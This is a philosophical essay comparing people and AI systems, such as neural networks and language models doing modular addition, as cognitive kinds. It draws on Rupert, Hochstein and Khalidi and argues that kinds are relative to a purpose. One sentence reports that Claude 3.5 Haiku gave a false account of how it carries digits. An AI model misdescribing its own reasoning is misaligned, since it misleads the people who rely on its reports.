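Counting shared properties doesn't help much in deciding whether two systems belong to the same kind, because anyone can list many trivial ones. Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, has a better test, a fuller version of his "tweak-and-extend". For example, physicists start with an equation for an ideal pendulum, add terms for friction and an outside push, and find that the adjusted equations fit many other systems. Rupert takes this as evidence that all these systems are harmonic oscillators. To check that a similarity between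 two models isn't incidental, a researcher varies the corresponding part of each system and sees whether the same other quantities change in both.

Two trigonometric networks easily pass this test. Adjusting only the frequencies turns a model of one into a model of the other, and removing a key frequency from either network spoils its answers. A person who adds in columns and a language model that relies on its written working should also pass, because altering a carry in the working should change both answers in the same way. Rupert thinks that no reasonable series of adjustments leads from a neural-network model to a lookup table.

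The table below compares each system with a person who adds modulo 113 on paper using column addition. The second network is instead compared with the first, because comparing it with the person would give the same entries as the first network's. The "cluster" column covers Smortchkova and Murez's view, with Rupert's test as the check.

| System | Computation | Algorithm | Implementation | Cluster |
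|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | Same | Same if she also adds in columns | Same if small differences between brains don't count | Strong |
| Lookup table | Disputed | Different | Different | None |
| Trigonometric network | Disputed | Different | Different | Very weak |
| Second trigonometric network, other frequencies (against the first) | Same | Depends on the level of detail | Depends on whether weights count | Strong |
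| Language model | Same where its answers are right | Same only if it relies on written column addition | Different | Partial |

The disputes about computation are over whether the person's function covers only sums modulo 113, as the lookup table and the network do, or sums in every modulus. A language model can at least accept a new modulus as input, which makes it the only machine listed in the table that might compute the wider function, though whether it does depends on the model.

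Another person might use a different method, and the language model's written working counts only if its answer depends on that working. Even then, as Griffiths and colleagues argue, behaviour that fits a symbolic procedure may come from a neural network that approximates the procedure very well. One dispute over how to count algorithms concerns the two trigonometric networks, which use the same algorithm or different ones depending on whether the description includes their frequencies.

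The implementation entries depend on whether a match requires another person to have the same connections between nerve cells, or the second network to have the same weights.

The first network is rated "very weak" because it can handle pairs it hasn't met, as a person can, but shares none of her steps or mistakes. The language model's "partial" assumes that it relies on written working. It would then share the person's answers and steps, and probably her dropped carries, but findings about how pressure takes up working memory, or how practice turns calculation into remembering, may well not apply to it. If it answers straight away, it shares little of the cluster, so the same model can get two different entries for the same sum.

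### Grouping for a purpose

Khalidi locates cognitive kinds at the computational level, but in his reply to Ward beneath *The Individuation of Cognitive Kinds* he allows that we can classify the same things in more than one way. Bird wings and aeroplane wings belong together for some purposes, presumably including the study of lift, but not for studying how bird wings evolved from more primitive structures. He says that researchers often choose to classify cognitive capacities partly by history, because what a capacity evolved for helps to explain what it is.

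Animal minds raise a similar choice. Cognition evolved separately in apes and corvids, the family of crows and jays. Fettahoğlu, in *Cognition As a Natural Kind*, points out that if psychologists classified by common ancestry, as biologists do, ape and corvid cognition would be different kinds. She looks for a classification that would allow them to be the same kind.

In *Categorizing the Mental*, the philosopher Eric Hochstein opposes the idea that psychology and neuroscience have a single correct scheme of categories, and that scientists should drop any category that doesn't fit it. Paul Griffiths had argued on such grounds against the category of emotion, comparing it to jade, a name that covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Hochstein replies that geologists still use "jade". A 2005 article treats the two minerals together because both form from watery fluids and record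 processes at the margins where the Earth's plates converge. Physicists likewise treat water as a continuous fluid when studying its flow through pipes, and as a collection of particles when studying diffusion.

Hochstein's psychological example is declarative memory, the memory for facts and events that people can state. Following the philosopher Carl Craver, he notes that no two hippocampi are exactly alike, so if every difference mattered, there would be as many kinds of memory mechanism as there are hippocampi. Which differences are small enough to ignore depends on what researchers want to know. Hochstein argues only that failing to fit one scheme isn't a good reason to eliminate a category, not that every category is as good as any other.

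In *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, Angelou (2025) applies similar thinking to Marr's levels themselves. She calls them a "leaky abstraction" for language models because researchers must choose where to draw the line between levels and justify that choice. Her pragmatist proposal, inspired by the philosophy of cognitive neuroscience, is about how to explain language models, not which kinds they belong to. But where researchers draw the line also affects kinds. If they may treat a network's weights as part of either its algorithm or its implementation, then whether two networks match "at the algorithmic level" depends on that decision.

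Put together, these considerations support an argument about AI systems and people.

1. A good classification is one that supports the predictions, explanations or decisions that people want from it.
2. People who compare minds and machines want several such things, and these depend on different properties of the systems.
3. So the best grouping for one purpose will sometimes be a poor one for another.
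4. So no single level, and no fixed combination of levels, gives the best grouping for every purpose.
5. So whether an AI system and a person share a cognitive kind has an answer only relative to a purpose.

Hochstein's examples support the first four steps well, but the last step also assumes that being a kind amounts to being a useful grouping. A realist can reject that assumption and say that water really is a collection of particles, and that treating it as continuous is a convenient fiction. Khalidi might resist the last step for a different reason: he thinks of kinds as "nodes in causal networks", so a purpose could determine which node interests us without affecting which nodes exist.

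### Does a purpose give an answer?

The obvious objection is that replying "for what purpose?" doesn't answer the question of whether a language model has the human capacity for arithmetic. Worse, people could choose the purpose to get the answer they want. A company selling a model could group it with people because both get routine sums right, and a critic could separate them because the model has no brain. Millière and Buckner trace the dispute over whether language models succeed through human-like capacities or shallow pattern matching to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. An objector would say that talk of purposes hides those disagreements.

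The reply is that the answer is a matter of fact once someone has fixed the purpose. Nobody can choose whether findings about one system predict the behaviour of another. Futrell and Mahowald accept something close to this when they agree that researchers must state which level they are aiming at and what evidence would bear on it. Three purposes show how well the reply works, and how well the cluster view handles the same cases.

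**Predicting errors.** Suppose a second network uses frequencies 2, 5 and 9 and weights them equally. An answer one too high or too low then scores 0.994, 0.962 and 0.877 at the three frequencies, a total of 2.83. The right answer scores 3, and every other wrong answer scores less than 2.83. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, an answer that is off by one gets one of the lowest scores. The two networks should therefore make quite different errors, and the imagined one would make the mistake we expect from a person counting round a dial. To predict which wrong answer a system gives, we would class the networks separately, but to predict whether carrying makes a sum harder, we would class them together and the person separately. "Predicting errors" is too vague a purpose to settle how to classify them, though each of the narrower questions has an answer. The cluster view groups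 the networks together for both questions, which is wrong for the first.

Someone who only needs correct sums in familiar conditions can ignore how a system works. If a system has answered 300 randomly chosen problems without a mistake, then with 95% confidence its error rate on problems of the same sort is below about 1%, however it works. For this purpose, the lookup table and a careful person are of the same kind, and the table may be more accurate. But it is hard to say which problems are of the same sort. A test of GPT-4's letter counting that included only problems with common answers would have overstated its accuracy on other problems.

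This purpose also shows a limit of the reply, because grouping systems by reliability puts a printed table and a person in one kind, and hardly anyone would call that kind cognitive. Someone who defends purpose-relative kinds has to say which purposes count as cognitive, and the natural candidates, such as explaining how a system thinks, bring back the dispute about levels. The cluster view easily excludes the table, but that doesn't help someone who only wants correct sums.

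The cluster view best explains why a researcher might expect a finding about people to hold for a model nobody has tested. If two systems already share many properties for a common reason, a new finding about one is more likely to hold for the other. For language models, one plausible reason is that they learned from text that people wrote. Smortchkova and Murez allow the cause that holds a cluster together to lie outside its members, for instance in a shared history, so learning from people's writing could qualify.

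If that is the reason, findings should transfer better when they concern behavior that shows up in writing. People and models are more inclined to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, and that habit often shows up in text. The limits of human short-term memory show up less, and the models in *CogBattery* recalled nearly twice as many words from a list as people did. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying also fits, since the model had learned how people describe addition without adding that way. The pattern is suggestive, but it would have to be tested on findings chosen in advance. And if the mechanisms differ, as Da Pelo and colleagues warn, findings could suddenly stop transferring even after a long run of successes.

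### Courts and companies

Courts and companies are a test case from outside computing, because they can make sensible decisions, as a person can, but by a process that may be very different. Suppose a defendant owes damages only if there was a contract and she broke it. One judge thinks there was a contract and she broke it. Another thinks there was a contract but she kept to it. The third thinks she did what the alleged contract forbade, but there was no contract. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that she did what it forbade, and two conclude that she owes nothing. A person who held all three majority opinions would be contradicting herself, yet no judge has made a mistake in reasoning, so psychologists' findings about faulty reasoning in individuals would give the wrong explanation of the court's inconsistency.

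The philosopher Christian List argues that economists' best theories treat companies as having beliefs and desires, so we should provisionally accept that they do. Rupert answers that the successful use of these words for both companies and people doesn't show that each word names a single kind. The model of a profit-seeking company may match a small part of human psychology, but memory, perception and most of the rest have no counterpart. On the purpose view, a company and a shopkeeper may well belong to the same kind when the aim is to forecast prices, and this doesn't require that a company believes things in the way a shopkeeper does.

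Rupert then tries to make the strongest case for group cognition. He describes a person's cognitive system as a set of mechanisms that contribute, in overlapping combinations, to many forms of intelligent behaviour. He measures this overlap by how likely some mechanisms are to contribute when others do. A slightly altered measure might fit the members of a group, and by his own test this would make group cognition a different species of the same broad kind.

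He ends up doubting it. A measure this general could also fit chemical systems. Most groups also do very few things. The US Supreme Court issues decisions and little else, while each of its judges can tell a joke or plan a holiday. Rupert made the same complaint about the narrow range of tasks handled by the AI of the time, such as chess programs and self-driving cars. The complaint applies fully to the 2023 network, but much less to current language models, which take on a wide range of tasks.

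Rupert also objects that we don't need group beliefs to explain what groups do. Suppose all the judges of an appeal court vote to uphold a conviction although none of them thinks the defendant is guilty. One may feel bound by precedent, and another may fear a riot if the defendant goes free. These reasons already explain the ruling, without a further belief held by the court. A lawyer might still predict the court's rulings by treating it as a single mind with settled opinions. But to change a ruling she has to persuade particular judges, so she does better to think about them individually. The best description depends on her purpose, as Hochstein would expect, and for each purpose there is a fact about which description works. This doesn't settle Rupert's question of whether the court has beliefs of its own. He thinks it is unlikely, though he leaves room for future evidence to change the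 answer.
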